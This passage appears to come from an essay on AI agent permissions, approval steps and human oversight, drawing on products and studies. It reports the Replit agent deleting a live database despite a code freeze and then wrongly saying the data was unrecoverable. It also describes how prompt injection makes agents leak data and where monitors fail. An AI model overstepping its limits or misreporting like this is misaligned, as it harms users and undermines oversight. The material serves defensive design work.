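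Full Access adds only two outcomes to those Codex can already bring about with approval, because an approver can already let a command run outside the sandbox. It mainly removes the approver. To delete a file outside its working folder, for example, the assistant needs approval from the user in Ask mode and from the reviewing model in Auto mode, but from nobody in Full Access. The share of outcomes it can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%. This almost purely vertical expansion is like letting the refund agent pay every refund it could previously only propose.

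OpenCode has a default mode called Build and a more restricted one called Plan. According to OpenCode's documentation, Plan denies file edits, except to the agent's own planning files, but does not generally deny shell commands. Both modes reach the same 537 outcomes, and in both a single participant is enough for each outcome. Shell access explains much of this, because the shell is a text interface that can run almost any program. Denying the agent one editing tool therefore affects its method more than the range of changes it can make.

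According to the same documentation, Build asks for approval before going outside the workspace, the folder the agent is supposed to work in. Chen and colleagues, however, found no outcome on their list that needed the user's approval. The documentation may not exactly match the version they audited, which is part of the problem with relying on a mode's name. An earlier edition of OpenCode's documentation listed shell commands among the things Plan could not run by default. A team that chose Plan for that reason would have lost the protection without any change in the mode's name.

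In Gemini CLI, the Default, Auto-edit and Yolo modes all reach the same 552 outcomes, but the user has to confirm 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and 7 in Yolo. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and reaches only 76 outcomes, most of which only involve reading information. It therefore removes 86% of what the agent could otherwise reach, while another product's mode of the same name removes nothing on the list.

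The average has to be read together with the reach because it covers only outcomes that are still reachable. Gemini CLI's Plan mode is far more restrictive than Default, but its lower average might suggest less oversight. The average is lower because Plan removes most of the outcomes that needed confirmation in Default.

### Agents that must agree and agents that can act alone

When developers add an agent to a system, the effect on authority depends on what the new agent is for. Suppose the online shop adds a second agent that, like its refund agent, can pay refunds of up to $50. Either agent can then pay a wrong refund on its own. If every refund instead needs the second agent's agreement, a wrong refund goes out only when both agents make a mistake. Chen and colleagues call the first arrangement replication and the second separation.

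To tell the two apart, they give each participant a score. For every outcome, a participant earns 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if the smallest minimal group that includes it has two members, 1/3 if that group has three, and 0 if it belongs to no such group. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so its score is

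(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

The user scores (279/2) / 599 = 0.233. The scores need not add up to 1, because each measures what a participant could do, not its share of a fixed amount of power. For a $30 refund, both refund agents would score 1 with replication and 1/2 with separation.

Codex's assistant can start other assistants to share the work. Each inherits its permissions and has the same score, 0.764 in Ask and Auto and 1.000 in Full Access. Starting ten adds ten assistants with the same authority and no additional check on any of them. OpenCode's Explore helper can bring about all 537 outcomes alone, just like the main agent, although the documentation describes it as read-only and meant for exploring code and the web. Gemini CLI limits some of its helpers more effectively. Its Investigator scores 0.115 because it can only read and search, and a helper that answers questions about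 the product scores 0.

Gemini CLI also has an optional feature called Model Review, which requires another AI model to allow a command before it runs. With it on, the assistant can still reach 552 outcomes in Yolo mode, but it can bring about only 11 of them alone, down from 545. The assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer's is 0.450. In Default mode, the 473 outcomes that already needed the user's confirmation now need three participants.

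A company that adds a reviewing model to check its assistant may also be adding a model that can act unchecked. The reviewer in Codex's Auto mode must approve 279 outcomes before they can happen, but it can bring about another 134 on its own, although its profile is nominally read-only. Of these, 104 involve only reading. Most of the other 30 change the state of a running program or terminal rather than a file, which the read-only restriction was not designed to cover.

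### How far this supports the first premise

Clear examples are enough to support the premise that a company *can* set breadth and authority separately, and Gemini CLI has an example of each changing while the other stays fixed. Switching from Default to Yolo keeps the reach at 552 but cuts the number of outcomes needing confirmation from 473 to 7. Switching from Yolo to Plan keeps the number needing confirmation at 7 but cuts the reach from 552 to 76. These are settings in a product that people use, which makes them better evidence than a scheme that merely has two axes.

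However, reach differs from task breadth, since a single task may use dozens of the 599 outcomes. OpenCode's Explore has about the narrowest assignment of any agent in the study, yet it can reach everything the main agent can. Its task breadth is small only because its developers describe its assignment narrowly. The measurements show that access and authority can vary independently, but none of the 13 configurations adds one kind of task without changing approvals. Removing the shell, as Gemini CLI's Plan does, is a very blunt way to narrow the range of possible tasks.

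The results also depend on which outcomes are on the list. Chen and colleagues compiled it for general-purpose agents on a computer, with 146 entries about files and content and 62 about applications and business records. A shop would want a different mix. Every entry has the same weight, so deleting a database counts as much as reversing the characters in a line of text. The finding that Full Access adds almost no reach depends on this equal weighting. The two outcomes Full Access adds are changing a password and activating a group membership, and a security team might care more about those than about a hundred text-editing outcomes. Chen and colleagues say users can substitute their own weights.

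They also fixed the circumstances of each outcome in advance, including which accounts and credentials the agent already had. If a company never gives its coding agent a login for the customer database, the agent will have less reach than the table suggests, whichever mode the company chooses. The products may also have changed since they were tested. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues told OpenAI and OpenCode about weaknesses in how their products check commands.

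The largest omission is information about the reviewers. Codex's Ask and Auto modes have identical rows in the table, although a person approves requests in one and an AI model does in the other. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present Auto mode as a safer alternative to Full Access for people who do not want to approve requests constantly. They report that the reviewing model approves around 99% of the requests that reach it. Nearly all the requests might be harmless, or the reviewer might let too much through. Counting participants does not show which is true, or whether a human user reads requests before clicking "approve". A minimum of two participants usefully guarantees that an assistant cannot act without an approval, but it does not guarantee that the approval involves any real judgment.

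### A code freeze that existed only in words

Chen and colleagues' main lesson is that a control limits authority only if it changes which participants can bring an outcome about. A code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system, had already failed to do this in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had declared one while building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

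The agent had plenty of instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's own account. SFist (2025) quotes another, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which amounts to an approval step with nothing to enforce it. But the agent had direct access to the production database, which held the live data, and SaaStr's team had not realized that the version of the app they were experimenting with used the same database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production at the time.

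By Chen and colleagues' method, the agent was the only participant needed to delete that database. Lemkin's instruction to show changes first was meant to require a second participant, and the freeze was meant to make the deletion impossible, but neither instruction changed which commands the database accepted.

Many of the details come from Lemkin's posts and from messages the agent generated afterwards, including a claim that it had "panicked". These messages are weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and at least one was wrong. It stated that the data could not be restored, but a rollback worked when Lemkin tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The deletion itself is not in doubt, since Replit's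 chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

Lemkin kept using the service and tried to freeze the code again on July 20. According to The Register, he posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke the new one.

Replit responded by changing the permissions. Its apps now have separate development and production databases, and Replit's documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. It can still delete a table from the development database, and publishing the app applies that deletion to the production database, but Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user to approve them.

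Masad also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze. The separation of the databases is more relevant to the first premise, because it removed the agent's authority over live data, and the access that went with it, while leaving the agent to build and edit the same kinds of app as before.

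## Whether adding tasks leaves an agent's authority unchanged

Replit reduced its agent's authority without changing the agent's tasks. The argument for separate grants also requires that a company be able to add tasks without changing authority. Horizontal expansion does this by definition, so the question is how often adding a task is horizontal. A company may assume that it is because the company raised no limit and removed no approval step, and still end up with an agent that can do something new without anyone's agreement.

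The easiest case is a second product line. Suppose the online shop starts to sell garden tools and sends those refund requests to its refund agent too. The rules differ, since garden tools have a longer guarantee, but the agent's data, limit and reviewers stay the same. It can do nothing to the shop's money or data that it couldn't do before. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give a condition that covers such cases. If *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that a plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set the agent already holds, the plan needs no new grant when

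*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

meaning that every permission in the first set is also in the second.

The condition applies to a plan rather than a task because different plans for the same task may need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted analysis service, and only the second plan discloses them to another party. Similarly, an agent that takes on delivery complaints could search all the shipping records or request the status of one order from the shipping system. A company that first looks for the plan needing fewer permissions will keep its additions closer to horizontal. It still has to find out whether the agent handles garden tools as well as it handles pans, and whether staff have time to read the extra requests.

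Once a task needs even one new permission, its effect depends on which permissions the agent already has.

### Tasks that combine

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, looks up industry figures on the web, summarizes both and e-mails the result to a distribution list. The company permits each step, but together the steps send out salary data meant for internal use. Nobody attacks the agent and no tool malfunctions. If the company had added e-mailing reports as a separate task, a review of that task alone would have found nothing wrong.

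Attackers can also exploit such combinations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named the best-known one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. This combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in a document they read. An attacker can therefore plant text that gets the agent to look up private data and send it away, a technique called prompt injection. The hijacked mail assistant in OWASP's example had all three elements.

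Suppose the shop has another agent that summarizes customers' accounts for its managers. The shop then asks it to read suppliers' e-mails and list late deliveries, and later to send the suppliers reminders. Sending reminders completes the trifecta, even though it looks like the most harmless of these tasks. Someone posing as a supplier can now e-mail the agent hidden instructions, and it may send customers' details outside the company without anyone's agreement. Nobody decided to give the agent that authority. In the terms Chen and colleagues used for coding agents, leaking the accounts was previously out of reach and now needs only one participant.

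Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It should at least be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the mention of changing state because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can do other damage.

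Under Meta's rule, a company that adds a task giving an agent the third property must reduce the agent's freedom to act alone or accept a new risk. The refund agent already has all three properties, since it reads customers' messages, has access to their accounts, and sends out money and replies. On a strict reading, it should not pay even small refunds unsupervised. The shop could reduce the risk by letting the agent open only the account of the customer who wrote in. An attacker then couldn't steal other customers' data, but might still trick the agent into paying out $50.

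The rule is a rough guide. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if the user confirms a warning blindly. Two properties can also be enough for harm. An agent that reads public comments and posts replies on the shop's page can publish something false at an attacker's request without access to private data.

Newer models may also have made the trifecta less dangerous. An August 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses a test Anthropic commissioned for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent ran in auto mode, which screens actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

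That caution seems reasonable. In 2025, Willison described research by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to their target got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defenses had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Better resistance to injection also wouldn't help with the salary summary, which involved no injected instruction.

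Combining tasks can also produce knowledge that no single source contains. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a personal assistant that reads a calendar, locations, e-mail and contacts, and can infer relationships between people that none of those tools disclosed. Preventing such inferences could make the assistant less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from combining facts from several sources.

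### Tasks that consist of authority

Some tasks, such as approving access requests or another agent's refunds, give an agent authority regardless of its spending limit. A company may overlook this if it describes the new task as "also handles approvals", as if it only added to the agent's workload.

Such tasks are most dangerous when the same agent also makes the requests. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes separation of duties as the principle that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The idea comes from accounting and finance, and the US standards agency NIST includes it in its catalogue of security controls. Bank C in Chen and colleagues' illustration follows this principle, but if one agent both requests and approves its payments, it becomes bank B, where one participant can make a payment alone. Every payment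 still has a request and an approval on file, so the records may look as orderly as before.

The two halves are sometimes harder to recognize. Suppose one of the shop's agents keeps the list of approved suppliers, and another pays invoices from suppliers on the list. Both jobs are routine, and an agent that is good at one would be a natural choice for the other. But an agent that did both could add a fictitious supplier, perhaps because of a forged e-mail, and then pay its invoice.

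Software can enforce the separation. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that agents rely on. In its governed mode, a version's author cannot approve it for use, even if that author is also a reviewer. The system applies this rule where it changes a document's status, so a faulty user interface can't bypass it. In *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, an agent can issue permissions to the agents it starts but never to itself.

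However, splitting the work between two agents may not be enough. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can by routing requests through each other. Two agents with separate accounts would formally satisfy the rule, but whether the second decides independently depends on how the first can influence it.

### Influence through shared files and messages

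Suppose the shop's telephone agent writes case notes, and the refund agent reads them when deciding whether to approve the telephone agent's larger refunds. A note saying that a manager has already agreed might be enough to get a refund approved. The telephone agent has no permission to approve anything, but its notes can influence the decision. If the shop also gives it the task of keeping the refund policy up to date, its influence grows again while its payment limit stays the same.

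*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to measure, before deployment, the authority that could arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. Parisel's "least autonomy" considers this combined authority as well as what one account can access, which is the concern of least privilege.

The model starts with a tree of the company's resources. The whole company is the root, at depth 0, and below it come divisions, departments and teams, with individual resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains them both. If that unit is at depth *D*, the distance between resources *u* and *v* is

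*d*(*u*, *v*) = max(*F*(*u*), *F*(*v*)) × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *F* is a sensitivity multiplier between 1.00 and 2.00. It depends on labels for confidentiality, integrity, and whether a resource involves approving access or having it. A resource also takes on the labels of the units above it. In Parisel's example, the company's wire transfers have a multiplier of 1.75, which gives these distances:

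| Smallest unit containing both resources | Depth | 2^−(2*D* + 1) | Distance at *F* = 1.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Controls team | 3 | 1/128 | 0.014 |
| The Finance department | 2 | 1/32 | 0.055 |
| The Operations division | 1 | 1/8 | 0.219 |
| The whole company | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |

An agent's span is the largest distance between any two of its permissions. Suppose the shop puts customer service and shipping in an Operations division and payroll in a Corporate division, and gives all these resources a multiplier of 1.75. An agent that handles refunds and delivery complaints uses resources that meet at depth 1, so its span is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.219. If the agent must also answer employees' questions about their pay, it needs to read the payroll, which meets the customers' orders only at the root. Its span quadruples to 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875, although it can only read the payroll and every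 approval step is still in place. Parisel's example sets a budget of 0.5 for each agent, which this agent would exceed only after the task is added.

Parisel then adds influence between agents. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages directly. Messages count as influence in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer. For a shared file, the model takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For messages, it compares all the permissions of both agents. If the distance reaches a threshold chosen by the company, an arrow goes from the first agent to the second. In the resulting influence graph, an agent's effective permissions are its own plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

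In one pair of agents from Parisel's example, the first can write to the wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorizations. Both are in Finance, so its own span is only 0.055. The second agent reads that queue and the release manifest in Engineering. The wire transfers and the manifest are 0.219 apart, which just reaches the example's threshold. This creates an arrow between the agents and raises the first one's effective span to 0.219. Both agents are well within the budget of 0.5, but the configuration still fails because the queue controls access to the manifest. The first agent can therefore approve an action and influence the agent that would carry it out. Parisel also flags the opposite arrangement, in which an agent that needs approval can influence the approver, as the telephone agent can with its case notes.

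A set of agents satisfies least autonomy if every agent's effective span is within the budget, the company has explicitly authorized every arrow, and no pair of agents has one of these dangerous relationships. A pair also fails if it brings together parts of the company that policy keeps separate. If a single agent can approve its own access, Parisel reports that as a separate problem.

### What the span leaves out

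The span measures how far apart an agent's permissions are, rather than how much damage they can do. The distance between permission to read a database and permission to delete it is zero because both concern the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves a scale of severity to future work.

The multiplier doesn't correct this, because Parisel limited its range so that structure always outweighs sensitivity. Two resources in the same division with the maximum multiplier of 2.00 are 2.00 × 1/8 = 0.25 apart, while two ordinary ones in different divisions with a multiplier of 1.00 are 1.00 × 1/2 = 0.5 apart. An agent that reads the canteen menu and the warehouse opening hours could therefore have twice the span of one that handles wire transfers and signing keys.

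The result also depends on how the company draws the tree and assigns the labels, and on the threshold and budget the policy owner picks. If the shop moved payroll into Operations, the agent's span would fall from 0.875 back to 0.219 with no change in what it can do. Because the span is a maximum, an agent that already works across two divisions could take on 20 more tasks without increasing its span, unless one involved a more sensitive resource.

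The threshold can hide influence that the graph is supposed to reveal. If all the permissions of the telephone agent and the refund agent are within customer service, at depth 2, the distance between them is at most 2.00 × 1/32 = 0.0625. That is below the example's threshold of 0.219, so the graph has no arrow between them, even though the requester can write to its own approver. A lower threshold would add an arrow for this pair, but it would also produce more arrows for someone to review.

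On the other hand, the model may flag influence that never occurs. It doesn't represent time or the order of steps, and an arrow means only that influence is possible, not that information flows. Parisel demonstrates the model on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be useful in a real one. It is probably best used to pick out added tasks that deserve a closer look, such as the payroll task, which a manager thinking only about payment limits would have approved.

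### Checking combinations when a task is added

The second premise is still useful despite these failures, because a company can check a new task against the permissions an agent already has. The number of comparisons is manageable: ten permissions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds only ten more, though it also adds 45 new groups of three. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes a policy language in which a company declares certain permissions mutually exclusive, and a program then looks for conflicts before deployment. The shop could use such a check to stop an agent from both keeping the supplier list and paying invoices.

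Other checks work while the agent is running. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any that would complete a prohibited pair. If every harmful outcome requires at least one pair on the list, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome. This guarantee holds only if the list is complete, the system checks actions one at a time even when several agents are working, and the list does not change during the session. Completeness is the hardest condition to meet, because someone has to identify each harmful pair, such as reading salaries and sending e-mail, before an agent combines them. Prohibiting pairs can also be too strict. Forbidding an agent to read private data and send messages in the same session would block the lethal trifecta, but it would also block many sessions in which the agent never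 reads untrusted content.

Jiang and colleagues avoid some of this strictness by attaching restrictions to data instead. Each piece of data has a set of permitted destinations, and anything made from several pieces may go only where all of them may go. If salaries may appear only on an internal screen, but industry figures may also be e-mailed, a summary of both may appear only on the screen. Combining tools can therefore narrow what the agent may do with data but never widen it.

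In tests on 82 tasks with five models, this rule cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. But the rule relies on people describing each tool and data source correctly. In one comparison, it blocked every attack with descriptions written by experts but only 27.3% with naive ones. It also becomes more restrictive as tasks accumulate in one session, because the system treats anything the agent has read as something that may affect what it writes next. Resetting the restrictions between tasks cut wrongful blocks on difficult harmless cases from 45% to 20%, which is a good reason to run a broad agent's tasks in separate sessions.

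Agents that share a limit need a shared record. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two. The remedy is for each agent to check the shared limit and reserve the item in a single step before buying, so that the two agents cannot both claim it.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking actions in combination works better than checking each one more carefully. They gave an agent a calendar task in which individually permitted disclosures could add up to more than the user had agreed to share. With no check, the agent shared too much in 22 of 60 runs. A check that compared each action with the purpose of the task still let through 20, no clear improvement. A check that added up the disclosures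 let through none and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A different model never overshared, so the size of the problem depends on the agent.

Pandey and colleagues also proved that some combinations cannot be caught by any check of this kind. Suppose an assistant may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. On a day with an ordinary meeting it offers 10 o'clock, and on an otherwise identical day with a confidential job interview it offers 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and only a comparison of the two days shows that the secret reason affected the answer. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must accept both offers, so it cannot catch this kind of leak, however capable it is.

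In one experiment, nine models judged leaks of this kind step by step, and eight of them never objected in 30 trials each. When shown both runs, eight caught the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials. This does not mean that agents often leak information this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not in 80 runs. But a company that asks its scheduling assistant to organize job interviews as well gives it secret information, and checking its actions one at a time won't reliably reveal whether that information affects the times it offers. It would be safer to have the assistant propose times in a separate session that can see only when people are free.

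## Whether an approval step keeps the decision with a person

Formally, a staff member who approves the agent's $300 refund makes the decision. The case for widening an agent's tasks early depends on staff making the decision in practice too. If they approve whatever the agent proposes, the agent is effectively issuing large refunds on its own judgment, although nobody at the shop chose to let it.

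### The right to decide and control over the decision

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A company's top executives, for example, have the right to reject a division's projects but often rubber-stamp them. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly the same things.

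In their model, a supervisor has the right to choose one of several projects, or none. Some projects are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. The supervisor learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A supervisor who knows the projects picks the best one. A supervisor who doesn't know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. With *e* at 0.9, the chances are:

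| Outcome | *E* = 0.6 | *E* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supervisor's own knowledge decides | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The subordinate's proposal decides | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| No project goes ahead | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The subordinate's real authority doubles between the two columns, though no right has changed hands.

How much this costs depends on how well the subordinate's proposals suit the supervisor. Let *B* be the profit from the supervisor's favorite project, and *α* the share of it that the supervisor can expect from the subordinate's favorite. Before subtracting the cost of the supervisor's effort, the expected profit is

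*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The fall in *E* reduces expected profit from 0.942*B* to 0.884*B* if *α* is 0.95, and from 0.78*B* to 0.56*B* if *α* is 0.5. A shop whose agent nearly always proposes the right refund therefore loses little when reviewers stop paying attention, as long as a wrong refund is not disastrous.

Holding *e* at 0.9 simplifies the original model, in which *e* rises as *E* falls because employees put more effort into finding good proposals when they expect fewer to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always give its supervisors more subordinates than would otherwise be profitable, because a boss who is too busy to interfere encourages initiative. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. A refund agent has no reason to study a case harder when its reviewer is busy, so the shop loses control without gaining initiative, and a constant *e* may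 describe the agent better than it describes an employee.

Other results from the model apply more easily to AI agents. Supervisors investigate less when their subordinates are well informed and want similar things, so reviewers have a sensible reason to look less closely as an agent improves. Supervisors are also more likely to rubber-stamp urgent decisions, and an agent's requests are often urgent in this sense because its work stops until someone answers.

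Reviewers also depend on the agent for much of what they know. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame them. If the refund agent writes "item arrived broken, policy allows full refund", a staff member who reads only that line relies on the agent's account of the facts as well as its proposal.

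### How new tasks use up a reviewer's time

Adding tasks can lower *E* without any change to the approval step. Suppose one member of staff reviews requests from an agent that handles four types of task. Each type produces six requests an hour that need approval, and a proper review takes two minutes. The reviewer then spends

4 × 6 × 2 = 48 minutes

of each hour on reviews. The shop now adds four more types at the same rate and keeps every approval step. By definition this is a horizontal expansion. But 48 requests an hour need 96 minutes of review, and the reviewer has 60. Spreading the hour evenly leaves 1.25 minutes per request. A reviewer who insists on two minutes gets through 30, so the queue grows by 18 an hour and reaches 144 by the end of an eight-hour day.

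The calculation underestimates the time needed for review, since it leaves out breaks and assumes that a reviewer can switch from dented pans to customs forms without slowing down. The shop could hire a second reviewer, but that would make the new tasks more expensive than they seemed. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether to delay approvals or rush them, and customers will complain about delays sooner than about the mistakes that rushing causes.

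*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation," meaning that agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through. Management researchers have studied a similar limit called the span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. They expect the answer to vary with the goal and the field, so the shop would have to find its own number.

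### How people approve agents' actions

The most quoted figure on approvals comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which states that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

As with the model that reviews Codex's requests, a high approval rate does not by itself prove careless review, because most requests may be sound. If 3% of requests are bad, a reviewer who reads everything and rejects exactly the bad ones approves 97%, the same rate as a reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading. The second reviewer catches only 3% of the bad requests. Aghion and Tirole noted a related problem with measuring real authority by how often bosses overrule subordinates, since subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.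 Anthropic acknowledges that most of its prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it also thinks the approval rate suggests that many users click without reading.

Measuring attention directly requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

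Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval when it published these results, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own files may well do better. The decline within sessions is more worrying, because an agent makes more requests as its tasks grow.

People did considerably better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, which may explain some of the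 difference. Some of the overreach was also arguably welcome, since 30 of 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

Survey answers suggest that people give some permission requests more attention than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own behaviour. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% of the 107 said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

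A prompt may also give even an attentive reader too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports, people had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

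These habits resemble automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably. The shop's approval screen may discourage corrections in the same way, because approving a refund takes one click, while rejecting it usually means investigating the case and writing to the customer.

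The most serious errors may be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts about agents and asked 73 experienced users to rate them. The users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Their ratings are perceptions rather than measured detection rates, but they fit the common-sense view that an agent that falsely claims to have finished a job causes more trouble than one that crashes.

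Experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default setting they disliked. Interruption also gives weaker control than approval, because it comes after the agent has started to act.

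This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical work on overseeing AI uses controlled, somewhat artificial checking tasks, and the data from real use come largely from one company's coding agent. A shop can't get its own *E* from these studies, but it could estimate it the way Anthropic did, by occasionally planting refunds that staff should reject and counting how many they catch.

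### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to require approval only for consequential actions. If half of the 48 hourly requests concern small sums and the shop lets the agent settle those alone, the reviewer again has two minutes for each of the remaining 24, or 48 minutes in all. This is a vertical expansion, because the agent gains formal authority over the small cases. But the reviewer had little real authority over them anyway, and regains some over the large ones. This seems worthwhile if the small cases are harmless in total, and the shop at least knows that the agent is deciding them.

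A company can also have its agent ask for approval of a plan rather than each step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap probably overstates how much more carefully people review plans, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Still, the rejected plans show that users don't approve everything they are shown. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Between those two approvals, Devin chooses the steps itself.

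Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions, though. Yan gave a second group of participants a model that reviewed each of the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Despite this nearly ideal filtering, participants approved 46% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. A third group wrote its own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they saw. That rate isn't strictly comparable, because they saw only the overreach that their own rules referred to them. Perhaps participants assumed that the actions they were shown had already passed some kind of check, but the experiment was not designed to explain the differences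 between groups.

Narrow permissions can add to the owner's workload, because an agent with little authority has to ask for approval more often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually, and more powerful permissions use more of it. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline and the owner gets one batched request. The owner could then see that an agent keeps needing the same permission and decide about it once. The proposal is untested, and a batch of 20 requests may be as easy to approve without scrutiny as 20 separate prompts.

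### Showing the reviewer more

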